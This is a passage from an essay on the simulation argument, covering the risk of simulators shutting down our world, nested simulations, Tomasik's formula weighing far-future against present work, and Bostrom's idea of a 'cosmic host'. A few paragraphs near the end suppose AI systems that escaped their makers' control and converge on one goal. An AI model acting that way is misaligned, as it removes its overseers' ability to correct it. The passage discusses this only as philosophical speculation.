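Simulators could instead change our world so that our computers failed or we lost interest in simulations. But Greene thinks this would often ruin their research. For instance, historians who wanted to know what caused the First World War might run thousands of slightly different versions of 1914 and look for patterns. They could learn little if they also altered the laws of physics or human psychology. Simulators who want entertainment might not mind such changes, so Greene's argument is strongest if most simulations are for research.

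In Greene's example, Margaret is a computer scientist about to run millions of simulations of her own past. Her program stops any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run the program herself, and lets the others continue for a natural lifespan. If Margaret decides to run it, the real Margaret probably made the same decision, so she is almost certainly one of the millions of copies and about to die. If she decides against it, the real Margaret probably did too, in which case there are no copies and running the program would have been safe. Each choice gives her a reason to make the other, and a civilisation deciding whether to simulate its ancestors could face the same problem.

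Once a civilisation is running simulations, it has new evidence about whether it is simulated itself. Thomas imagines a real world that creates 100 simulated worlds, each of which creates 100 more that create none. Of the 10,101 worlds, only 101 contain simulations, and one of those is the real one. Inhabitants who don't yet know whether their world contains simulations should put the odds that it is real at 1 to 10,100. If they find that it does, the odds improve to 1 to 100. They should still think they are simulated, but the odds of that are now about a hundred times lower, so a civilisation that started its first simulations and survived would have reason to feel relieved.

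In Motherboard, the philosopher Torres answers Musk with a "Simulation Doomsday Hypothesis". If our simulators also live in a simulation, shutting down their world or any world above it would end ours too. If each level could fail in ten ways, as Torres imagines, a world at the bottom of ten levels could end in 90 ways, and one at the bottom of 1,000 levels in 9,990.

We can't tell how likely any of these ways is by counting them. If each level above us has a 1% chance of failing in a given period, the risk is about 9% with nine levels and nearly 100% with 999. But 999 levels seem implausible, because the computer in the real world would have to do the computing for all of them. The limit on computing power that makes simulators likely to stop us also makes hundreds of levels above us less likely.

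If we live in a simulation, humanity's past survival gives us little reason to think it won't be shut down. Our 200,000-year history is good evidence that natural disasters capable of wiping us out are rare, but a simulation could have started last week with fossils and memories already in place.

*The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* uses the risk of shutdown to argue that we are probably not simulated. Any civilisation that might be simulated has a selfish reason not to run simulations, since doing so could provoke its own simulators or overload their machines. Each civilisation becomes safer by holding back even if others don't, so no treaty is needed. If mature civilisations reason this way, almost none of them will run simulations.

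Fear might persuade most civilisations not to run simulations, but it would have to persuade practically all of them to keep simulated people in the minority. If every civilisation matured and those that ran simulations ran a billion each, Bostrom's formula implies that fewer than one civilisation in a billion could ignore the danger.

Greene also sees a risk in testing whether we are simulated. In 2012 physicists at the University of Washington described experiments that might reveal signs of a simulation. If people found such signs, they might behave differently, which would make the simulation less useful to anyone running it to study history, and they might shut it down. The experiments are dangerous only if we are in a research simulation whose designers failed to hide the evidence, so the risk is probably small, but the harm would be the end of our world.

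### Does the far future still matter most?

In *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, Tomasik (2016) argues that the possibility that we are simulated weakens the case for working on the far future rather than helping those alive today, without making such work pointless. He suggests thinking of yourself as all your copies at once, real and simulated, because they all make the same choices. If simulations usually stop when their inhabitants learn to build simulations, only the real copies have a far future to improve. But every copy does some good by helping people or animals alive today, provided that the simulation includes them in enough detail for them to have experiences.

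He compares the value of the two kinds of work with a formula:

far-future value ÷ short-term value = T × D / (E/N + F)

E is the amount of conscious experience on Earth over the next century or two, and N is the amount an average civilisation creates in its far future. T is how much more it matters to influence a given amount of far-future experience, which could be unusually intense. D is a discount for how much harder the far future is to influence. F is the fraction of all far-future experience that occurs in simulations of planets about to settle space, as ours may be.

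Without simulations, F is zero, and if the far future contains 10^30 times as much experience as the present, the formula favours far-future work by a factor of T × D × 10^30. Tomasik sets T at 10,000 and D at one in 1,000, which makes the factor 10^31. If F is instead one in a million, the factor falls to about 10 million. Making the far future even bigger would not raise it, because civilisations with more computing power would also run more simulations of people like us.

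The conclusion does not require confidence that we are simulated, because even a modest chance of simulations removes most of the advantage people usually claim for far-future work. If there were only a 1% chance that F is as high as one in a million, far-future work would be about a billion times as valuable as short-term work, which is much less than 10^31 times.

By Tomasik's own figures, which he does not trust much, work on the far future still matters vastly more than short-term work. Short-term work would matter more if our influence on the far future were more than 10 million times weaker than he assumes. That could be true if later generations or AI systems undo nearly everything we try to make permanent.

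Simulated worlds might have long futures too, but Tomasik thinks most will be short, because the computing power needed for one long simulation could run many short ones, and because the years just before a civilisation spreads into space are especially interesting to study. Alternatively, nearly all civilisations might die before they can run simulations. There would then be few copies of us, but we should also expect a small far future, so this does not restore the original advantage.

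People who care only about what their real copy achieves can act as if they are real, even if they are probably simulated, because their choices could affect billions of years if they are real. This is reasonable, but it leaves out the good that their simulated copies could have done for the people around them.

### What simulators and other civilisations might want

Other civilisations could also affect our future without simulating us. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) uses "cosmic host" to mean the being or group of beings whose preferences dominate on the largest scale. The host might consist of simulators, civilisations that span galaxies, superintelligent AI systems or gods. He thinks a host probably exists because there are several ways it could. We might be in a simulation, the universe might be large enough to contain many advanced civilisations, or humanity might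 one day create a member of the host.

Simulators would have the most direct power over us. They could choose when our world ends and whether we ever develop superintelligence. They could continue the lives of people who die here, so a shutdown might not be the end for us. But they might have reasons to leave us alone. Bostrom compares them to parents who hope their child will take over the family farm but would refuse to inject the child with a serum that guaranteed it.

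Civilisations too far away to reach us could influence us more indirectly. Suppose one can predict how beings like us behave, and if it expects us to respect its wishes in our region, but only then, it will do something we value in its own. If we care about what happens there and can work out its policy, we have a reason to cooperate, even though we never communicate. Bostrom thinks arrangements like this, along with ordinary contact, could produce shared norms across the cosmos, and that we might have moral as well as selfish reasons to follow them.

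This depends on many uncertain assumptions. Advanced civilisations would have to care about places they don't control, their wishes would have to agree well enough to form norms, and we would have to discover those norms. Minds that evolved on other planets may not bargain in any way we would recognise, and some civilisations might prefer to hide from everyone else or ignore them. Bostrom allows that members of the host could have unrelated aims or be in conflict. If one civilisation forced its rules on the others, we would have reason to obey out of fear, but it is much less clear that we would have a moral reason to.

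Bostrom suggests that the host may want us to build superintelligence, because a superintelligent system could understand cosmic norms better than we can and would be a more useful trading partner. The host might therefore object to delays that could become permanent. A six-month worldwide ban would be more likely to become permanent than a six-month pause by one company, since public opposition might harden and the agencies enforcing the ban might become more powerful. If a company with a one-year lead paused for six months to check its safety work, competition would soon push it to continue.

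It is much harder to say whether the host would want that superintelligence to share human goals. Bostrom points out that human wants are fairly easy to satisfy, since most of us would prefer the certain use of one galaxy to a 1% chance of using 100. An AI system with similar wants might be easier to live with than one that always wanted more resources. But suppose the host consists mostly of AI systems whose makers failed to control them, and such failures usually produce the same goal. The host might then prefer us to fail too, because our AI system would share its goal.

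We know just as little about what would make simulators keep our world running. Delaying superintelligence might save them computing power if they plan to stop on a fixed date, but it would use more if they plan to stop when superintelligence arrives. The forum post *Our Reality* describes a hypothetical simulator that is itself an AI system with a goal we would find worthless, and that runs many worlds to see what kinds of superintelligence evolved creatures build. Such a simulator might have no further use for us once we had built ours.

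We know so little about what simulators or aliens would want that we have no good reason to raise or lower humanity's chances because of them. History gives some reason not to expect a rescue, since there is no good evidence that anyone from outside has ever stepped in to prevent child deaths or factory farming. Torres infers that if we have simulators, they are far from morally perfect. But they could have a reason for waiting that we don't understand, or our apparent history could be partly fake. It is also possible that nobody is watching, in which case any help during a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would have to come from people on Earth.
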